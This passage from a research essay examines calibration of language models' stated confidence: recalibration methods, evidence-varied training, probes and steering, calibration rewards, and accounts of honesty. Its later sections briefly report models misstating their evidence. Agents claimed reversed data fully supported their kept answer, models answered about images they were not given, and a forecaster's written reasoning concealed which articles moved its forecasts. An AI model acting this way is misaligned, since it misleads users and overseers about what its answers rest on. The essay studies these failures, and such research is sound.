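Correcting a model's stated confidence after training does not improve its use of evidence. Training the model to adjust its confidence to the evidence can also improve calibration, but mainly on cases like those in the training data. There is also some evidence that models are overconfident partly because they fail to consider the answer they have just given.

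### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Recalibration relabels a model's confidence values so that they match observed frequencies. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Temperature scaling uses only a. It is the same operation as changing the sampling temperature, with a equal to 1/T. In both methods, developers usually choose the numbers that give the lowest log loss on labelled cases they kept out of training.

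In the patient example, Platt scaling with a = 0.65 and b = −1.42 corrects both of the overstating model's reports, turning 90% into 50% and 1% into 1.2%. Temperature scaling can't correct both, because multiplying the log-odds by a positive number never moves a report from above 50% to 50% or below. At best, it turns 90% into about 81% and 1% into about 4.5%. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Model | Before | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
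|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| Constant | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Neither method helps the constant model, because any relabelling gives all its patients the same new value. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues prove that, for every proper scoring rule, the best possible relabelling removes all of the calibration error and no other loss. They call the remaining loss refinement error. With the Brier score, it is 0.055 for the overstating model and 0.090 for the constant one.

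Relabelling can still change the AUROC if it reorders the confidence values. Among the 100 answers in the earlier example, those given 55% confidence were right more often than those given 75%. Relabelling each group with its true accuracy would reverse the order of the two groups and raise the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.56. This makes better use of information already in the confidence values. Platt scaling preserves the order when its parameter a is positive, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

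### Refine, then calibrate

Relabelling can remove calibration error later, so developers can concentrate on refinement during training. Berta and colleagues base their "refine, then calibrate" method on this idea.

A neural network often goes through its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Developers usually keep the version from the epoch with the lowest loss on separate validation data. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which tend to be lowest at different epochs. A network may learn to separate its training examples almost perfectly and then give increasingly extreme probabilities. This makes it overconfident on new data, even while it still improves at telling the classes apart.

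Suppose a model has a calibration error of 0.01 and a refinement error of 0.10 after epoch 20, and a calibration error of 0.04 and a refinement error of 0.08 after epoch 40. The usual rule keeps epoch 20 because its total error is lower, at 0.11 compared with 0.12. But a good relabelling would remove the calibration error, leaving totals of 0.10 and 0.08, so epoch 40 is the better choice.

Berta and colleagues therefore fit temperature scaling after every epoch and keep the version of the model with the lowest validation loss after scaling. In tests on image classifiers and 196 tabular datasets, this generally gave a lower test loss than choosing the version by the usual rule and then applying the same scaling, though the benefit was less clear on small or easy datasets.

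They also analysed a simple case with two equally common classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution. A linear classifier then has an "expertise level", which depends on the direction of its weights, and a "confidence level", which depends on their size. The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal. Temperature scaling changes only the size of the weights, so it can remove all the calibration error without affecting expertise. When one class is more common, as healthy patients are in the example, the correction also needs the constant b.

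If developers calibrated a model first and then improved its refinement, they would probably have to calibrate it again, because its accuracy at each confidence level would have changed.

### The need for similar cases

A relabelling is only valid for cases like those used to fit it. Suppose a hospital relabels the overstating model's 90% as 50% and its 1% as 1.2%, then uses the model in a clinic where half the patients are ill. With the same test, 90% of patients who test positive there are ill, as are 10% of those who test negative. If the model still reports 90% and 1%, the relabelling makes its Brier score worse, raising it from 0.094 to 0.174.

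Language models also err in different directions on different tasks. Li and colleagues used one prompt to measure the confidence of four untrained models on three datasets, and no single correction would have worked for all four. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three datasets, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, was overconfident on one and underconfident on the other two.

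### Training on incomplete evidence

Li and colleagues wanted confidence that follows the evidence, so they trained models on the same problems with different parts of the evidence removed. They used two sets of medical cases and one set of general questions:

- MIMIC has 200 real emergency admissions, and the model chooses among four abdominal diseases.
- MedQA has 209 cases based on medical licensing questions, and the model names the diagnosis.
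- MuSiQue has 280 questions that each require three facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs.

For the medical cases, every evidence state included the patient's history. The researchers then added different combinations of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. For MuSiQue, the states ranged from the question alone to all three supporting paragraphs. If a state included one or two supporting paragraphs, the researchers added related but unhelpful ones to bring the total to three, so the model could not judge the evidence by counting paragraphs. All states of the same problem went into the same set, either training or test.

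The researchers then sampled ten answers in each state, without letting the model reason first, and used the share of correct answers as the success rate. They graded MIMIC answers by exact match. Another language model graded MedQA answers and the MuSiQue answers that did not match the reference.

To measure confidence, they asked the model to reply "A" if it had enough information to answer correctly and "S" if it needed to seek more. Its confidence c was the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and S. They trained a copy of the model to bring c close to the success rate p, using the loss

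loss = −p × ln(c) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − c)

From the history alone, the untrained model was right about the newborn with Hirschsprung disease 20% of the time, but its confidence was 96%, for a loss of 2.58. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when confidence is also 20%. Li and colleagues prove that as the average loss approaches its minimum, both the between-problem and within-problem parts of the error in their Proposition 1 must approach zero. This guarantee covers only the kinds of evidence states included in the average.

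The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B. The Brier score here compares confidence with the success rate, and the change correlation compares changes in confidence with changes in the success rate.

| Dataset and measure | Untrained | Platt scaling | Trained on complete evidence only | Trained on all evidence states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, Brier score | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| MIMIC, AUROC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
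| MIMIC, change correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| MedQA, Brier score | 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.107 |
| MedQA, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MedQA, change correlation | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MuSiQue, Brier score | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.078 |
| MuSiQue, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| MuSiQue, change correlation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

On MedQA and MuSiQue, Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, achieved more than 80% of the improvement in the Brier score that came from training on all evidence states. On MIMIC, it achieved about half. Training also improved the AUROC, which Platt scaling could not do. The other three models showed the same pattern. Across all four, training lowered the Brier score by 5% to 28% compared with Platt scaling and raised the AUROC by up to 0.16.

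The model trained only on complete evidence was a control. It took the same number of training steps and could learn which problems were hard. It ranked answers better than the untrained model, but its Brier scores were no better than Platt scaling's, apart from a tiny advantage on MedQA. This suggests that the variety of evidence mattered, not just the extra training.

Training on all evidence states also corrected the clearest failure on MuSiQue. When the last paragraph of a three-step question was missing, training lowered the model's confidence from 71% to 16%, much closer to its success rate of 6%. The trained model was responding to the paragraphs' content rather than their number. When the researchers always showed two of the three supporting paragraphs, its confidence was low without the final paragraph and higher with it.

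The model's confidence also became more accurate in the newborn's case. After training, its confidence was about 50% with the history alone or with one inconclusive addition, and 97% once it had the biopsy. The squared error in its average confidence fell from 0.151 to 0.007, and the error in how its confidence changed between states fell from 0.104 to 0.015. It was still too confident with the history alone, where its success rate was 20%.

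One loss function repaired both failures here because it penalized both. A further test shows that on new data a model can become more responsive to evidence and yet worse calibrated. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA and tested it on MIMIC. Its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.75 and its change correlation from 0.25 to 0.32, so it followed the evidence better, but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. The model succeeds about 50% of the time on MedQA and 81% on MIMIC, and its confidence on MIMIC stayed close to 50%. When the model was trained on MIMIC and tested on MedQA, its Brier score improved from 0.268 to 0.189, but it remained overconfident.

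The training also changed only the confidence, because the answers still came from the original, unchanged model. An agent that keeps its old answer when someone reverses the data would still do so after this training, though it might become less confident. The skill may also have little to do with self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict Kimi K2.6's success, its Brier score was at least as good as that of Kimi K2.6 trained to predict its own.

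### Can ignoring the answer cause overconfidence?

Ignoring evidence does not by itself make a model overconfident, as the constant model shows. Overconfidence requires something else, such as a habit of reporting high confidence. A model that has this habit and doesn't lower its confidence when an answer is doubtful will be overconfident whenever questions are hard.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue in *ADVICE* that this is a main cause of overconfidence in language models. When a model states its confidence after answering, the answer is part of its input, so different answers to a question should usually get different confidence. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two older open models, up to 30 different answers to the same question. For each pair of answers, they compared the model's probability distributions over confidence ratings using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for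 identical distributions and about 0.69 for completely different ones. Most values were close to zero, so the stated confidence hardly depended on the answer.

They then trained three models, including these two, on one to two thousand trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. The training had four goals:

- Keep the model able to produce the right answer.
- Make the distributions of confidence for the two answers different.
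- Give the right answer the higher average confidence.
- Make the two average confidences add up to 100%.

The table shows ECE (in percentage points) and AUROC before and after training. MMLU tests broad knowledge and LogiQA tests logical reasoning. Neither was in the training data.

| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trivia | 21.9 | 6.2 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
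| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 21.0 | 5.6 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LogiQA | 39.1 | 11.9 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 16.9 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 26.9 | 8.6 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA | 53.8 | 23.0 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Accuracy changed by at most about 3 points, so it cannot account for most of the fall in ECE. When Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with blank padding, the models in the examples they show stayed confident before training but became much less confident after it, which indicates that training made them rely on the answer.

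An experiment that tested the training goals separately gives some support to the claim about cause. When Gemma was trained only to keep producing right answers, its ECE on trivia was 23.0 points. Adding only the goal of giving different answers different confidence reduced it to 8.6, while adding only the 100% goal reduced it to 21.1. But this is not a clean test, because if a model gives high confidence to everything, the easiest way to separate two answers is to lower its confidence in one, which in itself reduces overconfidence. Another method, ConfTuner, trains the confidence rating with a version of the Brier score and has no explicit goal of separating answers. On the same trivia questions, it gave Gemma an ECE of 5.7 and an AUROC of 0.83. Training confidence specifically to depend on the answer is therefore one way to repair both measures, but not the only one.

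### Intervening inside the model

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, answer factual questions from three datasets and rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They selected cases where the model answered wrongly and became much less confident when they replaced its answer with the right one. They then compared the model's activations for the two answers and identified the ten components that contributed most to the difference in confidence. These components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across the three datasets.

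The researchers then changed these components while the model was rating its confidence. Ablation replaced each component's output with its average from the cases with substituted answers, while steering only shifted the output in that direction. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, ablation reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. This is good evidence that the components help cause the high ratings, because the researchers intervened on them directly.

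Ablation probably removed some of the information that separated Llama's right answers from its wrong ones, while bringing its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Steering at half strength left a higher ECE (0.063) than ablation did, but gave a better Brier score (0.146, against 0.161 for ablation). Ablation's lower ECE is therefore not evidence that the model became better at recognising its mistakes.

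Platt scaling achieved a lower ECE than either intervention in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, but it needed labels for half of the questions. On PopQA, it reduced Llama's ECE to 0.008. Temperature scaling only reached 0.302, probably for the same reason that it fails in the patient example. Most of Llama's answers were wrong, but its ratings were high, and temperature scaling cannot move a rating from above 50% to below it.

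In a control experiment on Qwen, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with the right answer, another form of the right answer, a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase. All four replacements lowered the model's preference for high ratings by similar amounts. This suggests that the components respond mainly to whether the answer is the one the model gave, rather than whether it is right. The result may not hold for all answers, since the researchers had selected cases where the right answer lowered confidence.

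### Confidence in its own answers

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the effect of authorship more directly. They showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one version the answer appeared in the model's own turn, and in the other it came from the user. They tested all four options of every question in both versions, so the answers being judged were the same.

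The models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, by 10, 18 and 26 points. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, had the same bias, with differences in confidence of 8, 11 and 22 points.

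In ordinary use, a model's choice of an answer is some evidence that it rates the answer as likely. Here it was no evidence, because the researchers had assigned the model every option in turn. The four confidences should have added up to 100%, but their average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from a failure of invariance, since an irrelevant feature of the input raises the model's confidence.

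Presenting the model's answer as the user's is a partial remedy that requires no training, but it doesn't remove the main cause, which is instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow instructions). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model with its version from before this tuning and found that the tuning raised ECE, measured from token probabilities, by 13 points on average. Adding the chat format raised it by less than 3 more.

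### Rewards for calibration

Developers can also build calibration into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Usually the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence,

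reward = y − (q − y)²

One might worry that a model would give answers it knew were wrong, with 0% confidence, to avoid the penalty. The expected reward rules this out. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which leaves

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest probability p of being right and reporting that probability as its confidence q, which scores p² on average. Log loss would not work in place of the Brier penalty, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0.

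Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of these paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The table compares the resulting model with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The figures for other datasets are averages over six datasets not used in training.

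| Test questions and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Other datasets, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Other datasets, calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward improved discrimination as well as calibration and lowered accuracy only slightly. Still, most of the gain on HotpotQA came from calibration. A model that was right 63% of the time and always reported 63% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.23, close to the 0.21 achieved with the calibration reward.

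The model had some ability to rank its answers even without the new reward. After ordinary training, its token probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, while its stated confidence did no better than chance. The results do not show whether the new reward made confidence follow the evidence, because Damani and colleagues compared confidence across questions and did not measure how it changed when they removed a paragraph from the same question.

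*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) points out that ECE may fall after reinforcement learning simply because accuracy rises, so a lower ECE does not always mean better confidence.

Later work found that discrimination does not always improve. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the same reward lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model's confidence stayed at a few high values. Its success rate was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that models trained with calibration rewards reported the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers.

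The explanation in *On the Pitfalls* is that a model can only learn from confidence values it actually tries. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and two other models reported less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their responses. For a value that the model reports with probability π, the training signal is

π × (expected reward for that value − average expected reward)

If a model gives "30%" as its confidence only once in a thousand answers, the training signal for doing so is at most a thousandth of its possible size, even when 30% is the right number. The model can then lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by moving between "90%" and "95%", without learning to give low confidence to wrong answers. This may explain why Damani and colleagues had more success, since they started from a base model and trained it on many questions with missing evidence, but nobody has compared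 the two set-ups directly.

The proposed remedy is a round of ordinary training before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong answers 20%. The average target is still 40% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%), so the targets are calibrated for the question while separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then used equal numbers of responses at each target, so that low confidence appeared in training as often as high. The model was trained to report the target confidence for wrong responses, but not to imitate their reasoning. On 16 sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, this step improved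 both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, with similar accuracy.

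## Which failure matters more for honest AI?

If honesty means saying what one believes, misreported confidence is the more serious failure, because a model can ignore its evidence and still report its belief accurately. Some accounts of honesty also require calibration or care with evidence, and under those accounts a model that ignores its evidence can be dishonest too.

### What honesty requires

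*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguishes truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means avoiding statements one does not believe. The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) tests honesty in this sense. It first questions a model in a neutral setting to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but a sincere mistake does not. Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but not more honest.

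On the narrow account, the constant model in the patient example is honest because it believes that a patient with a positive test has a 10% chance of illness and reports 10%, even though that belief is badly informed. The overstating model makes better use of the test, but it is not honest, because it believes the chance is 50% and reports 90%.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, want a model to answer the questions it knows and admit when it does not know. They cannot observe what a model knows, so they infer it from accuracy. Their honesty score compares a model before and after training. It averages the share of questions beyond the model's knowledge that it declines and the share of questions it used to get right that it still answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before training. After training, it declines 30 of the other 40, answers the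 remaining 10 wrongly, and declines 6 of the original 60. Its score is (0.75 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.83.

This score cannot distinguish a sincere mistake from a bluff, because the ten wrong answers lower it by the same amount whether the model firmly believed them or was guessing. Calibration has the same weakness when used to measure honesty, since a model that reports too much confidence may actually be that confident.

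Anthropic's published standard for its Claude models covers both failures. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask that Claude base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and that it avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. They add that honesty partly means "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself". A model that ignored a test result would fall short of this even if it reported its belief accurately. But they consider non-deception and non-manipulation probably the most important properties, and these concern a model's effect on other people's beliefs.

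OpenAI seems to separate the two failures more. In October 2026, it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That would rule out misstating confidence. Careful use of evidence seems to fit better under another value, care, which includes doing work that people can rely on.

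An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had one rule against lying, another against factual and reasoning errors, and a third about expressing uncertainty, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The third was only a guideline. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes guidelines as weak defaults that context can override, whereas users have to override the stronger rules explicitly. But these levels determine who can set a rule aside, not how bad it is to break it.

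### Accuracy and stated confidence inside small models

Poor calibration does not prove that a model misreports its confidence, since the model may sincerely overrate its answers. To find misreporting, researchers need some other measure of what the model believes. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for one inside three older open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). They used four sets of questions, from mathematics problems to trivia, and three prompts, which asked for only an answer, only the model's chance of answering correctly, or both.

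For each question, they measured the model's success rate over 50 attempts. They then trained a linear probe to predict this rate from the activations at the end of the answering prompt, before the model had written anything. For the base version of Qwen, the probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it only had to rate itself. On new questions, the success probe explained up to 55% of the variance in success rate, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

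A linear probe gives each activation a weight, and the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Miao and Ungar compared the two probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the probes were little more similar than chance would predict. Comparing sets of ten directions gave a similar result. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have information about their own accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence.

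The angle between the probes is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.8, and success depends on one of them while stated confidence depends on the other. The probes would then be perpendicular, but their outputs would still have a correlation of 0.8. The models' poor calibration is more direct evidence that their reports leave out useful information.

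Miao and Ungar also found that the prompt affected how the model's internal representations of confidence and accuracy were related. They defined a direction for confidence by subtracting the average activations in low-confidence cases from those in high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only had to rate itself, the two directions had a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of confidence. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so being given both tasks seems to have been enough to cause the change.

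To test whether the confidence direction controls what a model reports, Miao and Ungar wrote 11 versions of the rating prompt that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from those for ratings above 75%. They averaged these differences over questions and added a multiple of the result to the model's activations while it rated itself.

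| Model and questions | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 29% | 66% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trivia | 46% | 61% | 68% |

The table gives average stated confidence at the strongest settings listed, 0.75 times the standard amount up and down. Steering had less effect on Qwen's answers about trivia, but the direction clearly influences the confidence the models state. Directions from the base models also worked on the versions trained to follow instructions. Steering down reduced the average confidence of Llama's version from 88% to 11%.

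Finally, they used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question and steered the model towards it. On mathematics, ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. But the target came from a probe that the researchers had trained on right and wrong answers and then recalibrated on further labelled questions, so steering made the model state the probe's number. This shows that researchers can control the confidence a model reports, but not that the number was ever the model's belief.

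The models in these tests rated themselves before answering. Their overconfidence therefore cannot have the cause that Seo and colleagues propose, which is that models fail to consider the answer they have just given.

### Forecasts and written reasoning

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict world events from news articles. They trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether each forecast would turn out right. On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time.

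The probe of the model's activations was no better than stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758, so the stated confidence mainly needed rescaling. The ECE comparison is also biased towards the probe, because the probe was trained on the outcomes of earlier forecasts and the stated confidence was not adjusted using them. In a separate test on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of a model trained for good calibration, and its ECE was then slightly lower than the probe's, at 0.125 against 0.143.

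Results from GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open model, are better evidence that activations contain information missing from the model's stated confidence. The probe had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.69 for stated confidence, and it kept its advantage in cases where the model had not yet written an answer or a probability in its reasoning. Rescaling the stated confidence without changing its order could not have closed this gap. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was no longer statistically significant after a similar check.

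Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning disclosed the evidence that affected its forecasts. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of them, the stated probability moved by more than 5 points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the full prompt.

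A reader of those 107 forecasts could not have learned from the reasoning that the article affected the probability. The model did respond to the evidence, and its failure was one of transparency rather than calibration. The true rate may be lower, though, because each probability was an average of only three runs, and some of the shifts could be due to chance rather than the article.

The forecaster was much more open about false evidence. When the researchers added a misleading article to each of 489 prompts, the model accepted and cited the article for 81% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it for only 2.5%. The model was honest on the narrow account, because it usually admitted what had persuaded it. But Sarfati and colleagues note that it treated any plausible article as strong evidence, which makes it gullible.

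The written reasoning may also have mattered less than it seemed to. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster skip its reasoning, it stated nearly the same confidence and gave its usual answer to 67% of the test questions. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. A forecaster whose answer is mostly fixed before it starts writing could easily fail that standard.

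### How a model produces a stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account of what models report. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model, and asked for its confidence after it answered a factual question. They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when asked, or evaluates its answer earlier and then retrieves the result.

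The evidence suggests that the model evaluates its confidence before it is asked for a rating. Its activations already contained information about confidence at the line break right after the answer, before it had read the request. When the researchers copied these activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence cases had no such effect.

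They then blocked the flow of information between parts of the text. Blocking access to the question and answer when the model gave its rating had no more effect than a control, but blocking access to the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings. So the model seems to evaluate its answer as it finishes writing, then store the result and report it when asked.

The evaluation also contained information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Yet stated confidence was slightly worse than the answer's average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Some of the extra information may have been unrelated to whether the answer was right.

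If Kumaran and colleagues are right, an overconfident report can be faithful, because the model may be accurately reporting a self-evaluation that is too favourable. This appears to conflict with Miao and Ungar's conclusion that models have information about their accuracy but fail to report it. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before the answer and Kumaran and colleagues asked after it. Model size is probably not the main reason, because Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B. Both findings could also be true if a model stores one evaluation that it reports and has other information about its accuracy that never reaches that evaluation.

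### Does a correctness probe read a belief?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers finds whatever in the activations best predicts success, which may not be anything the model believes. Similarly, a teacher who knows a class well may predict that a student will get a question wrong even when the student is sure of the answer, but that doesn't make the student dishonest.

The constant model shows how serious this problem is. It ignores the test result but reports its belief accurately. It says 10%, bets as if the chance were 10%, and gives the same figure however often someone asks. Its input still includes the test result, so its activations probably do too, at least in the early layers. A probe trained on patients' outcomes could use that information to give 50% after a positive test and 1.2% after a negative one. A researcher who treated the probe's output as the model's belief would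 wrongly conclude that the model knows the right probability and misreports it, mistaking insensitivity to input for dishonesty.

Other results support this concern. Li and colleagues found that one model could learn to predict a second model's success at least as well as the second model learned to predict its own, so predicting success may not require self-knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues could read information about correctness from activations at some positions in the text, but changing those activations had no effect on stated confidence. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from probes without such interventions. Miao and Ungar intervened on the direction for stated confidence but only read the direction for accuracy, so their results do not show that the accuracy direction affects the model's behavior.

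A probe is better evidence of belief if its output also predicts the model's behaviour. When Sarfati and colleagues removed or added an article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases. A stronger test would change the activations the probe reads and check whether the model's answers, bets and hedging also change. Researchers can also check whether the probe itself is computing the answer from the prompt, as Sobotka and colleagues did in their strategic games.

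Models probably misreport their confidence to some extent, since their reports often fail to reflect differences that appear in their activations or in repeated answers. But nobody has shown how much of their overconfidence is misreporting and how much is sincere error. Even clear misreporting would not by itself be lying under definitions that require an intention to deceive, since a model may simply have learned from its training text that experts sound sure.

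### Negligence and wilful ignorance

People do not always accept sincerity as a defence. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that an old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants, who die when it sinks. The shipowner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because he had stifled his doubts instead of honestly investigating them. Clifford added that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. By the same reasoning, a good calibration record would not excuse a model that ignored its evidence.

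English law distinguishes carelessness from wilful ignorance. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company's directors had wrongly told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. The House of Lords held that a careless false statement is not fraud if the speaker honestly believes it. Lord Herschell added that he would not have accepted the belief as honest if the directors had deliberately ignored the facts or avoided asking about them.

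Most models that ignore evidence are closer to careless than dishonest, since there is little sign that they avoid it on purpose. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when a system could feasibly have known this. Telling a patient with a positive test that illness is unlikely would probably qualify. But they propose this as a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, so failing to meet it through ignorance does not make a model dishonest in their sense.

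A stronger argument is that answers often imply something about what they are based on. If a doctor asks a model how likely a patient is to be ill given a test result, the model's answer implies that it has taken the result into account. The constant model's answer of 10% matches its belief, but the doctor will wrongly think the figure reflects the test result. Askell and Carlsmith's standard of non-deception rules out misleading people through implication or technically true statements, as well as outright lies.

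Real models sometimes create this kind of false impression. Asadi and colleagues found models answering questions about images they had not been given, as if they had seen them. Zhang and Li's agents sometimes kept their original answer after the data was reversed and claimed that the data fully supported it. In those cases, failing to use the evidence led directly to a false statement about it. But the agents that kept their answer usually did not make that claim, so ignoring evidence and misdescribing it are still separate faults.

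### Can something be a belief if it never responds to evidence?

The philosopher Grace Helton offers an argument that would make evidence use more basic to honesty than accurate reporting. In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2020), Helton argues that people must be able to revise their beliefs when they meet relevant evidence against them. The argument has two premises:

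1. People are rationally obliged to revise their beliefs in response to relevant counter-evidence.
2. If people are rationally obliged to revise a mental state, they are able to revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they have now.

A state that a person is unable to revise is therefore not a belief, though it may be something similar, such as an assumption or a pretence. Helton wrote about people, but if the argument also applies to models, and nothing in a patient's file could change the constant model's 10%, then that figure is not a belief. The narrow account of honesty compares a statement with a belief, so it could not classify the model's report as honest or dishonest. A tester would have to show that a model responds to evidence before asking whether it is honest.

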